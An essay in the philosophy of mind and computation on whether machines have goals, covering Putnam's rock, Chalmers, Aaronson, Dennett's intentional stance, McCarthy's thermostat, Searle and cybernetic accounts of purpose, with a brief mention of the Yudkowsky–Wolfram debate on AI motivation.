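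An article in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, similarly argues that advances in other technologies don't produce acts of will. Even the Large Hadron Collider, the giant particle accelerator near Geneva, doesn't seem about to take over the world. If sophistication of any kind were enough for a will, the collider should be a good candidate.

### A rock that sorts numbers

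All of this assumes that there is a fact about which program a system is running. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that there isn't, at least on a simple view of what running a program means. He was arguing against functionalism, a theory he had helped to found, which holds that having a mind consists in having the right pattern of internal states, whatever they are made of. He claimed that every ordinary physical object goes through the states of every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

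The trick is easy to reproduce with the sorting program that turned 3 1 2 into 1 3 2 and then 1 2 3. Put a rock in the sun at noon and watch it for three minutes. Light and heat keep changing it slightly, so its exact physical condition is different each minute. Call the four conditions r1, r2, r3 and r4. Then decide what each of them stands for:

```
time      rock    first reading    second reading
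12:00     r1      3 1 2            1 2 3
12:01     r2      1 3 2            1 3 2
12:02     r3      1 2 3            3 1 2
12:03     r4      1 2 3            3 1 2
```

In the first reading, the state "1 2 3" means that the rock is in condition r3 or r4. Each change in the rock then matches a step of the sorting program, including the last, which leaves the sorted list unchanged. In the second reading, the rock starts with an ordered list and scrambles it. Nothing about the rock makes one reading better than the other.

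Putnam's general argument assumes only that the object doesn't return to exactly the same condition during the period in question. He defended this assumption by pointing out that the object's surroundings constantly act on it, rather like signals from a clock. The argument covers only automata that receive no inputs. For automata with inputs and outputs, he made the weaker claim that anything with the right outward behaviour also counts as having the right internal states.

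If running a program were as easy as this, universality would hardly matter, because even a rock with no computing power would run every goal-seeking program. It would sort the list and scramble it in the same three minutes. Whether we said the rock had every goal or none, we should expect the same behavior from it.

### The lists the rock never saw

David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher of mind, replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a program determines what would happen in other cases as well as the states it goes through on one run. Had our sorting program started with 2 3 1, it would have gone to 2 1 3 and then to 1 2 3. In Putnam's mapping, no condition of the rock stands for 2 3 1, so the mapping doesn't specify what the rock would have done with that list.

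Chalmers then found a way around his own objection. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which can be anything that changes steadily, such as a radioactive element. Suppose it also contains a dial, which can be any feature that could have been in one of several positions and would have stayed there. We can let the first dial position stand for a run that starts with 3 1 2, the second for a run that starts with 2 3 1, and so on through the remaining orders. If the dial had been in its second position, the rock would have passed, as the clock changed, through states that we read as 2 3 1, 2 1 3 and 1 2 3. The rock's states therefore also match the runs that didn't happen. Inputs make this harder, but it can still be done with an object that also records its inputs.

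Chalmers's final condition therefore concerns the internal structure of the states. A real sorter has a separate physical part for each place in a three-number list, and how each part changes depends on what is in the others, as the program requires. If someone changed the 2 to a 0 when the list was 1 3 2, the machine would go on to 1 0 3 and then 0 1 3. The rock with a clock and a dial has no part that holds the third number, so no one could make that change. Chalmers calls an abstract machine with this kind of divided state a combinatorial-state automaton.

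This is a much more demanding test. Ordinary computers pass it because engineers built them with the right parts. Cellular automata pass it too, since each cell is a separate part and the rule determines how it responds to its neighbours. Rocks still implement some computations, and Chalmers accepted that everything implements the most trivial one, a machine with a single state that never changes. But a system can implement a simple program without implementing a sorter, a chess program or a mind.

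### When the encoding does the work

Anyone who finds claims about what would have happened too vague can instead ask how much computation an interpretation requires. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the American computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the suggestion that a waterfall plays chess if we interpret its movements in the right way. He asks us to imagine using the waterfall to choose our moves. We would have to translate the position on the board into a state of the water, let the water fall, and translate the result back into a move.

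Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consulted the waterfall, another program could play as well without it, using about as much time and memory. If he is right, the translation between chess and the waterfall does all the computation needed to choose the moves. With a real chess computer, by contrast, the programs that pass positions to it and display its replies can be short and fast, and anyone who unplugged it would need another way to do the search.

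We can see the same thing in our rock. Three numbers have only six possible orders, so a table covering them all takes only a few minutes to write, and it's easy to overlook how much the table contributes. Twenty numbers have 20!, or about 2.4 billion billion, possible orders. Nobody could write that table by hand, so we would need a program to fill it in, and that program would already be a sorting program.

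Aaronson's test has a weakness, because it measures how useful a system is to somebody outside it. Suppose a computer encrypts everything it does, including its answers, and everyone then loses the key. The computer is now no more help with chess than the waterfall, but losing the key doesn't seem to change what is going on inside it. Failing the test is therefore good evidence that a mapping is a cheat when the translation repeats the whole computation, but weaker evidence when the translation is merely hard for us to find.

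### Wolfram's rock and box

The same two replies bear on Wolfram's claim that only history separates a rock from a box of uploaded minds.

Suppose one of the people in the box remembers leaving a glass of water in the kitchen, and we change the location in that memory to the bedroom. If the upload is faithful, she will look in the bedroom. The box has parts that correspond to her memory, her thirst and her movements, and those parts affect one another as they would in her brain. No part of the rock is related to her in that way. We could write a table that matches the rock's changing states to her whole day, but altering the rock wouldn't change where she looks for the glass unless we also rewrote the table.

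Aaronson's comparison gives the same result. To find out what she is saying, we need a way to read signals from the box, and that can be far simpler than a person. To find the same conversation in the rock, we would need a translation that worked out what she was going to say, which would mean simulating her ourselves.

So we can describe how the box and the rock differ now without mentioning the past. A perfect copy of the box that formed by chance this morning would differ from the rock in the same ways, although it would have no connection with our civilisation's history. It is harder to say whether the people in that copy would have goals of their own, and neither Chalmers nor Aaronson was trying to answer that question.

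Wolfram's argument differs from Putnam's. He says that the rock's electrons may be doing something as sophisticated as what the box does, not that the rock is running the same minds. That is compatible with the last three paragraphs, but they do challenge his further claim that only history distinguishes the rock from the box. Two systems can be equally sophisticated and still perform different computations, as the two chess programs did. If the rock were running some other goal-seeking program that we had failed to notice, we would expect parts of it to respond to disturbances as that program required. The rock's complicated motion alone gives us no reason to think that any parts do.

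### Do machines want anything?

In November 2024, Wolfram discussed AI for more than four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The contents list for Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024) includes a debate on AI motivation and anthropomorphism. Both men have also set out their positions in writing.

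Yudkowsky starts from outcomes, using the example of a chess game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a much weaker player. We can't predict Kasparov's moves, because if we could, we would play as well as he does. But we can confidently predict that he will win. For Yudkowsky, believing that Kasparov is a strong player amounts to making this kind of prediction, which works just as well for a machine.

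He and Nate Soares apply similar reasoning to advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post about the book on the blog Computational Complexity, they accept in the third chapter that AI doesn't have wants and desires of its own, but argue that we can reason about it as though it did. On that reading, their warning requires only that machines reliably push events towards some result, whether or not the machines have motivations.

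According to the article in Communications of the ACM, AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, doesn't "want" to win, and people program goals in advance. The second claim is nearly right for Shannon's machine, because a person wrote its scoring formula. It is less accurate for AlphaGo. Its makers chose winning as the target of its training, but the training process set the millions of numbers it uses to judge a position. Where the goal came from does little to improve a human opponent's chances against either machine. AlphaGo may well have no motivation to win, but that doesn't affect predictions based on its play.

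Wolfram's statement that an AI on its own has no goal is also compatible with such predictions. He can agree that AlphaGo steers its games towards victory and still deny that victory is AlphaGo's own goal, since people chose it.

They disagree more seriously about where the direction comes from. Wolfram thinks it has to come from outside the machine. Yudkowsky and Soares think training can produce a system that pursues ends nobody chose, much as evolution favoured a taste for energy-rich food and people came to enjoy sweeteners with no food value. We would have to learn what a particular system does across many situations, and perhaps how its parts produce that behaviour, to find out who is right about it. Proving that the underlying computer is universal would not help either side, because it is universal whether or not it is running the AI.

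## Is a goal only a useful way of describing a system?

If we assume that Kasparov wants to win, we can predict that he will beat a much weaker player without knowing anything about his brain. Perhaps a goal is only a description that helps us predict what a person or a machine will do. But people very readily describe things as having goals, even pieces of cardboard. If goals are descriptions, we need some way to tell good descriptions from bad ones.

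### Two triangles and a disc

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a stop-motion film, about two and a half minutes long, with a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc cut from cardboard. The shapes move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. The psychologists showed the film to three groups of women students.

They asked one group of 34 students to write down what happened. Only one kept almost entirely to geometry, and even she once called the large triangle "he". All the others described living beings, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, but she arrives with another man. The two men fight, the first man chases the girl around a room, and she escapes with the second.

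Another 36 students were told to treat the shapes as persons, and all of them did. More strikingly, they largely agreed about the details. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive or in similar terms, and 33 said that the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear. The remaining 44 students were also told to treat the shapes as persons, but they saw the film backwards. Nearly all of them did so, but their stories had much less in common. In one story the large triangle was a prisoner who escaped his executioner, and in another he was a father quarrelling with his wife about their child.

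Heider and Simmel used the reversed film to work out what people were responding to. When one triangle ran into the other, which then moved off, viewers saw a blow, and reversing the film reversed who hit whom. But nobody saw the door push a triangle in either direction, probably because the door never moved by itself in the rest of the film. When the small triangle and the disc circled the house with the large triangle behind them, nearly everyone saw a chase. In the reversed film, the large triangle was in front. Of the nine students who clearly said who was responsible for this movement, four saw the others chasing the large triangle and five saw it leading them. They chose whichever explanation fitted the character they had already given the large triangle. Heider and Simmel conclude that "we cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves".

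The cardboard shapes had no motives, so people can certainly see motives where there are none. It is less clear how many of these students were mistaken. A person can write that the triangle "tried to get out" without believing it had a goal, just as Smith could say that a cell in his automaton thinks it is at the centre of a palindrome. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chase" in their own summary because a purely geometrical account would have been too complicated to follow.

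The stories fail in a way we could test, though. If we erased the disc from the film, the large triangle would move exactly as before with nothing to chase, whereas a dog chasing a rabbit turns when the rabbit turns.

### Good manners at the keyboard

People might be more or less careful with a machine that answers them than with a film, which doesn't respond to anybody. In 1994 Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University published an experiment on whether people are polite to computers. Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment and describes the original method in detail in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*.

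Each student studied 20 facts about American culture with a computer tutor and then took a 12-question test. The computer told all of them that they had answered eight correctly, and praised its own teaching. Some students then rated the tutor on the same computer, and others on an identical one in the next room. People tend to rate an interviewer more kindly when he asks about himself than when somebody else asks about him. If they treat computers the same way, students should give higher ratings on the computer that taught them. The ratings were 5.6 on that computer and 4.5 on the other, with ten students in each group. Ratings on the teaching computer also varied less from student to student, which the experimenters took as a sign that students were telling white lies.

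Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves concluded that everybody responds socially to computers, automatically and whatever their experience. They argued that this has an evolutionary cause. Our ancestors met rich social behaviour only in living creatures, mostly other people, so we have no separate way of reacting to a machine that gives similar cues. They distinguished this response from anthropomorphism, which they defined as a conscious belief that the machine has human characteristics. Their theory is known as "computers are social actors", or CASA.

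In 2022, Heyselaar tested 132 participants, who gave an average rating of 5.7 on both the same computer and the other one. She suggests that a computer with any social behaviour was a novelty in the early 1990s and no longer is. The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* fits this idea, reporting no effect among adults aged 18 to 29 but an effect among older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51. Heyselaar admits that her participants may instead have been polite to both computers because they assumed the two shared their data. The original comparison also involved only 20 people, so it may have exaggerated the effect.

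None of these experiments addressed whether the computer wanted anything, and people can be polite out of habit. If the 1994 result was sound, people at the time judged the same machine differently depending on where they sat, but a generation later they no longer did. Their reactions are therefore weak evidence about the machine. Some ascriptions of goals may still be correct, just as people who mistakenly see faces in clouds and wallpaper also correctly see them on other people.

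### A thermostat with three beliefs

John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, thought that people could correctly ascribe beliefs and wants to machines if they did so cautiously. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) calls such an ascription legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, its past or future behaviour, or how to repair or improve it. An ascription can be legitimate without being very useful, as in his example of a thermostat.

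McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on.

He grants that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he chose the example partly to provoke. He does claim they have a modest benefit for describing thermostats in general. One thermostat may contain a bending metal strip and another an electronic sensor, but the same three beliefs and one goal describe both.

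Describing devices as having beliefs and goals was more useful when McCarthy's own house overheated upstairs. The upstairs thermostat might have mistakenly "believed" that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat might have mistakenly "believed" that the water was too cold. In fact, a controller had "tried" to turn off the flow of hot water and "couldn't", because a valve was stuck. The plumber could tell from each description where to look, and could have done so whatever the parts were made of.

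To avoid ascribing beliefs and goals to everything, McCarthy judges a whole set of them together. New beliefs should come from observation or follow from old ones, the set should be reasonably consistent, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two sets account for the behaviour equally well, he prefers the one with fewer beliefs, so he ascribes none to a stone that just lies there. Complexity alone isn't a reason to ascribe beliefs or goals, and he finds it hard to ascribe either to a car, even though a car is more complicated than a thermostat.

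McCarthy gives six reasons for describing a machine by its goals even when we have a complete listing of its program. We usually can't observe what state the program is in, and a simulation of it might be a billion times too slow. A goal may let us conclude something about the program that no finite number of simulations would establish. A description by goals may also be easier to understand than the listing, closer to what the designer had in mind, and better at showing how two programs differ. He points out that all six reasons concern the limits of what we can find out and work out, which seems to invite the objection that goals are only a cover for our ignorance.

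### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett made similar proposals in the 1970s, and McCarthy said their views were very close. Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance when we use its material make-up and the laws of physics, the design stance when we assume it will work as its designer intended, and the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent. To predict from the intentional stance, we work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and assume it will do whatever serves its desires according to its beliefs.

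*Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, uses the weather as an example of something we take the physical stance toward. With a chess computer, we can take any of the three stances. An engineer could trace the currents through its circuits, a programmer could follow Shannon's scoring formula and search through the moves, and an opponent could look for the best move on the board and expect the machine to find it. The opponent's method is by far the quickest, but it fails if the program has a bug, and both the opponent's and the programmer's methods fail if someone spills coffee on the circuits.

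Dennett's *True Believers* tries to combine two views of belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, a matter of fact inside a person that others can guess right or wrong. On the second, it is more like having style or talent, which is partly a matter of interpretation. Dennett thinks that all it takes for a system to have beliefs and desires is that the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour. On this account, a system's goals don't depend entirely on our attitude, because we choose whether to take the stance but not whether its predictions are reliable.

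Dennett argues that attributing beliefs and desires to a lectern doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't have predicted before. One could say that the lectern believes it is standing in the best place in the world and wants to stay there, which would explain perfectly why it doesn't move. But we already knew it would do nothing, and made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

### Bars, dots and a glider

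In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to explain what kind of fact makes the stance work. He begins with six pictures, each made of 900 black and white dots. A program printed five black bars in each picture and then added different amounts of random error. In one picture the bars are almost perfect, in others they are speckled, and in one the errors hide them completely.

You can always send one of these pictures by listing its dots one at a time, which takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this list the bit map. If the bars are nearly perfect, describing them and listing the exceptions is shorter. With one dot in a hundred wrong, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 73 bits. With a quarter of the dots wrong it takes about 730, and with half of them wrong this method saves nothing, because the bars no longer help predict the colour of any dot. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if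 some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

The same test works for the Game of Life. Suppose a grid of 100 by 100 cells contains only a single glider. The bit map takes 10,000 bits, one for each cell. The glider can be in about 10,000 places, and 14 bits are enough to specify which, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384. It has four headings and four shapes in its cycle, so specifying one of the 16 combinations takes another 4 bits. A reader who knows what a glider is therefore needs only 18 bits.

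Dennett argues that two people can't meet that condition just by agreeing in advance to call a picture "Fred", because a scheme of names has to cover every possible picture, and the names then become as long as bit maps. Our glider code can cover every picture if we add one bit at the start to indicate whether a glider or a full bit map follows. We also have to explain what a glider is, but only once, however many we send.

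Most of the saving comes from leaving out the empty cells. We could list any five live cells in 70 bits, 14 for each. The glider's regular shape saves another 52 bits, so the glider is a real pattern by Dennett's test.

But the 18 bits specify only a place, a shape and a heading. Suppose we add that the glider wants to reach the bottom right-hand corner. In empty space, this doesn't improve on what we can predict from the heading. If an eater is in the way, the glider goes straight into it and disappears. Adding the goal makes our predictions worse in this case, because we might expect something that wanted to reach the corner to go around the eater.

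So a pattern can be real without being a goal. Mentioning a goal is justified only if the description that includes it is better than the best description without one, not just better than a list of cells.

### The chess player on the grid

Dennett's main example is a chess machine built inside the Game of Life that plays against itself. He quotes an estimate by William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the Game of Life, that a self-reproducing machine with a universal computer inside it would take about 10 trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre across, the screen would be three kilometres wide, and anyone far enough away to see the whole pattern would see only a haze.

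An observer who suspected that the haze of gliders was a computer could follow symbols and machine states instead of gliders. If the observer also realised that the computer was playing chess, they could work out the best move and predict the next stream of gliders, which might represent a rook taking a queen. The prediction could be wrong, since the program might play badly or stray debris might break the machine.

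We can roughly estimate how much knowing a chess player's goal shortens a record of its moves. Shannon estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves. If we don't know what the player is trying to do, recording its choice takes about 4.9 bits. Dennett says that we can usually rule out ninety per cent of the legal moves by taking the intentional stance. That leaves three, and recording a choice among them takes about 1.6 bits. If the machine always picks one of those three, the record of its side of a 40-move game shrinks from about 196 bits to about 63.

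This description takes far fewer bits than one that treats the moves as arbitrary, but it still takes 63 bits for every game. The program has a fixed length, and with it we can work out every move exactly from what the opponent played, so over enough games it takes fewer bits. The starting grid and Conway's rule do even better, because together they determine everything that will ever happen on the grid.

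The advantage of describing a system by its goal is that predicting its behavior takes less work. Dennett compares finding White's most likely move in your head with calculating the state of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps of the cellular automaton that runs the chess program. The comparison is fair for someone who has only the cells, but someone who had the program could run it on an ordinary computer and get the answer at once, so the goal would save much less work. Dennett defines a real pattern by the length of a description but defends the intentional stance mostly by the effort it saves, and he gives no rule for weighing one against the other.

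The goal still has one advantage over the program as a description, because "it is trying to win" also helps us predict Kasparov, or a chess program we have never seen. McCarthy's description of the thermostat is useful in the same way, because it still applies after somebody replaces the parts.

### Would a perfect physicist need goals?

A being that knew the position of every particle and could calculate the future from physics alone would never need to mention a goal. Doesn't that show that goals exist only for observers who know too little to do this?

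Dennett replies with a story about a Martian who can do this. The Martian watches an Earthling listen to a woman on the telephone telling her husband to pick up some wine on his way home with his boss. The Earthling predicts that within the hour a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating the path of every particle involved, but it cannot see how the Earthling did so with so little information.

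The Martian has calculated one route to this outcome. If there had been roadworks, the husband would probably have taken another road, and if the shop had been shut, he would have tried another. Each time the car arrives with the wine, although the particles move quite differently. Poplog quotes Dennett's conclusion that such patterns impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor". If the Martian repeated its calculation for thousands of slightly different starting points, it could discover the pattern that the Earthling was using, which was there in the husband's behaviour all along.

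McCarthy had earlier imagined observers who knew all the physics of their world and still needed the concept of a goal. These observers are robots made of cells in the Game of Life. Each is a self-reproducing universal computer, and they cooperate and compete in pursuit of various goals. They know Conway's rule, and each has a record of how its world began, so in principle they can work out everything that has happened since.

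A simulation run inside a world is always slower than the world itself, so the robots can't simulate their world fast enough to catch up with the present. No shortcut can work for every configuration either, because someone could then build a robot that predicted its own next action and did something else. McCarthy concludes that a successful robot would have to ascribe purposes and beliefs to the others and assume that they will act accordingly. He says he has no idea how to prove this.

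If he is right, any observer who lives in the same world as the things it has to predict needs to ascribe goals to them, so the need isn't a specifically human defect. However, the robots' need to ascribe goals to one another doesn't show that the ascriptions are true. To show that, we have to rely on Dennett's point that the husband would have got home with the wine in many other circumstances, which would be a fact about him even if nobody had ever tried to predict his behaviour.

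Dennett also thinks that predictive patterns tell us about causes. If a restaurant puts up a sign that reads "Free Lunch", we can predict the size of the crowd by asking how many passers-by can read it, so the sign will draw more people in New York than in Tokyo. Its colour and lettering matter less than what people come to believe. Similarly, if a chess player leaves a queen undefended, we can expect many different programs to take it, whatever the pieces are made of.

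### One thermostat, two goals

Even if goals are patterns in behaviour, a system could have more than one set of them. McCarthy was fairly confident that each system has just one. He compared working out a system's goals to solving a cryptogram, where we guess at a cipher until the text makes sense. We can't prove that our solution is the only one, but people almost never find two different solutions unless the text is very short.

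A thermostat does so little that more than one goal can fit its behaviour. Suppose somebody holds a candle under it. The metal strip inside warms up, the heating stays off, and the room gets cold. We could say that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and mistakenly believes that it is, or that it wants its own strip to be at 20 degrees and correctly believes that it is. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour. McCarthy offers two versions of his thermostat's beliefs and says it isn't clear which is better.

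Dennett thinks that this can happen even with people. He imagines that Brown and Jones each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. Both make good money betting on what she will do, but they don't always place the same bets. When one of them is wrong, for example about whether she will order steak or lobster, he puts it down to noise. Dennett allows that they might even disagree about whether Ella will kill herself, and that her doing so need not prove that one theory was better overall. He argues that the patterns described by the two theories could both be real, with no deeper fact to decide which one describes her actual beliefs.

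This is hard to accept in Ella's case, and there may never be two equally good solutions for anyone whose behaviour is so rich. McCarthy observes that if there often were, we would notice it with the people we know. Dennett's conclusion seems right for simple machines. It is also a problem for anyone who hopes to find a thermostat's own goal by watching it, because if two different goals fit its behaviour equally well, that behaviour can't show that either is the thermostat's own.

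Critics have tried to tie the description to the system's internal structure. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that a belief is real only if some structure in the brain encodes it, rather like a written sentence. By that standard, only the chess program described earlier whose formula includes a term for unprotected pieces would have the goal of protecting its queen, even though both programs protect it. Dennett would count the pattern as real in both, because a regularity can be visible in behaviour without being written down anywhere inside the system.

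Millhouse (2021) proposes a middle way, in which a physical system has a pattern only if a short program can faithfully interpret the system as having it. This would rule out the rock that sorts numbers, because its table of translations grows with every list we add. But it would probably not distinguish between the thermostat's two goals, since both are easy to read from the position of the strip.

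A system's inner workings also matter for prediction. *grokking the intentional stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses whether a goal that fits a system's past behaviour will still predict what the system does in new circumstances. A description that predicts behaviour in new circumstances requires further assumptions about how the system produces it.

### The thirsty lawn

John Searle, an American philosopher, thought this approach confused a metaphor with a fact. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he asked what it would take for McCarthy's thermostat, a lump of metal on the wall, to have real beliefs, the kind that can be nervous, dogmatic or superstitious. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compared a person who is thirsty after a day without water with a lawn that is "thirsty" after a week without it. The person really has a desire, while everybody understands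 that we speak of the lawn only as if it had one.

Searle argued that if we dropped the distinction between having a goal and being described as if one had it, everything would have a mind. We would have to say that water running downhill is trying to reach the bottom and cleverly choosing the easiest way. Even if that description gave useful predictions, they would not make it true.

Dennett's view doesn't imply that everything has goals, because he can treat the water in the same way as the lectern. We can predict where water will run from the slope of the ground, and we gain nothing by adding that it wants to get to the bottom. Likewise, anybody who knows that grass turns brown without water can predict what will happen to the lawn.

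The thermostat is a harder case, because treating it as an agent does help slightly. Dennett denies that there is a sharp line between real beliefs and as-if ones. In *True Believers* he imagines improving a thermostat step by step. It gets more ways of detecting the temperature, then eyes to see whether the people in the house are shivering, then the ability to order its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other things that its inner states could be about, and its supposed beliefs look more like beliefs about a room. He finds no point in this process at which a real belief first appears. He also argues that human purposes themselves come from evolution, so they differ less from a machine's than Searle thinks.

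The gradual improvement is a good answer if Searle's complaint is that a thermostat is too simple. It also suggests a way to settle the candle problem. A thermostat that could detect people shivering might turn the heating on even though its strip was warm, and that would give us a reason to say it was concerned with the room.

This answer is less convincing about thirst. The woman in the locked room will take water if someone opens the door, and Dennett can count that disposition as part of the pattern. But her thirst is also unpleasant for her, and a description of what she would do leaves that out. Someone could add sensors to a thermostat for years, until it predicted its owners' comfort extremely well, and still give no one a reason to think that a cold room was bad for the thermostat. So Searle's objection doesn't affect claims about goal-directed behaviour. It is strongest against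 people who infer motivation directly from successful prediction, as Dennett did when he called it a small step from a chess computer's goals to its desires.

### Short descriptions and simple ones

Dennett's test resembles Wolfram's idea that we speak of purpose when describing a system's purpose seems simpler to us than describing its mechanism. But Wolfram's idea depends on how the description seems to us. Dennett agrees that observers notice different patterns, but he says a pattern is there whether or not anyone notices it. If we rewrote the speckled bars as a string of hexadecimal digits, hardly anyone would see the pattern, though a creature with other senses or interests might.

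Dennett also expects a good description to make money for people who bet on its predictions. Astrologers have a system of patterns, which their followers find in all sorts of events, but he remarks that people have got rich only by selling these patterns, never by betting on them. An astrologer's account of last week might seem simple to believers, and so satisfy a criterion based on what seems simple to the observer, but it wouldn't help them predict next week.

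Wolfram would say that we can describe the thrown ball by a purpose as well as by its mechanism. On Dennett's view, we have no reason to take the intentional stance toward the ball, because treating it as an agent that wants to keep the action low adds nothing to what Newton's law already predicts.

Dennett and Wolfram agree more when several patterns fit equally well. Dennett then leaves the choice to the observer's practical interests, such as how much calculation she can do and how serious her mistakes would be. Unlike Wolfram, he thinks most candidate patterns don't fit well enough to be among the options.

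Wolfram's row-doubling automaton is a less obvious case. The description "it doubles its input" is short and reliable, and it lets us predict the result faster than working through the rule step by step. But it describes only an outcome. Adding a goal would make our predictions worse, because we would then expect the automaton to repair a damaged row, and it doesn't.

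## Does reaching the same end despite obstacles show a goal?

Unlike the row-doubling automaton, a thermostat still reaches its end when somebody interferes. Some philosophers and engineers have thought that this is all it takes to have a goal. We could then test whether a system has a goal by disturbing it and seeing whether it still ends up in the same place. The answer would depend on the experiment, not on how convenient we find it to talk about goals. The difficulty is that a marble in a bowl would also have a goal by this test, because it rolls back to the bottom when pushed.

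### The clock, the gun and the torpedo

The idea took its modern form during the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had been trying to predict the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. They wrote *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It classifies behaviour by what an outside observer can see, and calls behaviour purposeful if we may interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event.

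A machine can have an assigned purpose without behaving purposefully in this sense. A clock tells the time, but its hands go round without heading for any final condition. People use guns to hit things, but hitting things isn't part of how a gun works, and anyone can fire one at random. The behaviour of a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is goal-directed, because it steers towards a ship.

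The torpedo does this through negative feedback, meaning the remaining error controls the next correction. Suppose it points 40 degrees to one side of the ship and each second turns through half the remaining angle. The error falls to 20 degrees, then 10, then 5. If the ship swerves and the error jumps to 24, it falls again to 12 and then 6. A shell from a gun doesn't correct its course, so it misses if the ship swerves after the gunner fires.

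Feedback can also fail if the correction is too large. If the torpedo turns through *k* times the error, the new error is (1 − *k*) times the old one. With *k* = 1.5 the errors run 40, −20, 10, −5, so the torpedo swings past its target but settles down. With *k* = 2.5 they run 40, −60, 90, −135, and it swings more and more wildly. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow compared this kind of failure to a symptom of damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. A patient who lifts a glass of water may swing it more and more widely as it nears the mouth, until the water spills.

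They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under feedback control. This dealt with the old worry that explaining behaviour by its end requires a future event to act on the present. The noise of the ship's engines reaches the torpedo before the torpedo turns, so every cause comes before its effect. They didn't address whether hitting the ship matters to the torpedo, an omission the philosopher Hans Jonas later criticised.

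### The empty mousehole

The philosopher Richard Taylor replied in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the definition is too broad. A clock that happens to stop at midnight on New Year's Eve ends in a definite correlation in time with the new year, and a stone that rolls downhill and stops against a wall ends in a definite correlation in space with the wall. Requiring that we "may interpret" the behaviour as directed to a goal doesn't exclude the stone, since we may interpret its behaviour that way too. Taylor thought that purposeful behaviour also requires a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about.

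Rosenblueth and Wiener answered in the same year, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They argued that if science is to use the concept of purpose at all, we must be able to recognise purpose from behaviour, without speculating about what is inside the thing that behaves. If we call an animal's behaviour purposeful because of what we observe, we should say the same about a machine that shows the same observable traits. This is a fair reply to the objection that purpose requires desires and beliefs, but it doesn't deal with the example of the stone. The 1943 paper provides a better answer to that example, because no signal from the wall ever changed the stone's course.

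The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) that there may be nothing to send a signal. A cat may crouch for an hour at a mousehole with no mouse behind it. We would say that it is waiting for a mouse, but no signals from a mouse control its behaviour, and it can't reach a correlation with an animal that isn't there. The same goes for explorers who looked for the fountain of youth, and for a torpedo launched into an empty sea.

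R. B. Braithwaite, a philosopher at Cambridge, proposed that behaviour is goal-directed if it would lead to the goal under many different conditions. A cat crouching by a mouse hole, for example, would catch a mouse if one came out now or in ten minutes, on the left or on the right. Scheffler objected that the cat then has too many goals. It would also get some cream if somebody put a bowl down beside the hole, so by the same reasoning it is waiting for cream. Similarly, if a torpedo would follow an underwater loudspeaker as readily as a ship, we can't tell from its behaviour whether its goal is the ship or the noise.

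### A marble, a thermostat and a damaged glider

Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, gave the best-known repair of this approach in *Teleology Revisited* (1977). He treats a goal as a state of the system itself, so nothing outside the system has to exist for it to have a goal. On his account, a process is goal-directed if it is plastic and persistent. Plastic means that the system can reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes. Persistent means that other changes in the system make up for a disturbance, provided it isn't too large.

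Nagel's example is the proportion of water in human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. If someone drinks a lot, her kidneys remove more water. If she drinks nothing, her muscles and other tissues release water into the blood. The proportion stays nearly the same because the amounts removed and released change.

A marble in a round bowl seems to have both properties. It comes to rest at the bottom from any point on the inside, and if we flick it, it rolls back. Few people would say that reaching the bottom is the marble's goal, and Nagel didn't want to say so either. He therefore required that the parts of a system that compensate for a disturbance be able to vary independently of what they correct.

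If the bowl has radius *R* and the marble is a horizontal distance *x* from the centre, gravity pulls it back along the surface with a force of *mgx*/*R*, where *m* is the marble's mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. In a bowl of radius 10 centimetres, the pull is a tenth of the marble's weight at 1 centimetre off centre and a fifth at 2 centimetres. When the marble is displaced by a given distance in that bowl, the pull cannot be different or absent.

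A thermostat passes because a cold room and a running boiler have no such connection. The laws of physics allow every combination of the two. A room can be cold with the boiler off if someone cuts the wire, or warm with the boiler on if an electrician wires the thermostat backwards. Only the thermostat links them in the way that keeps the temperature steady.

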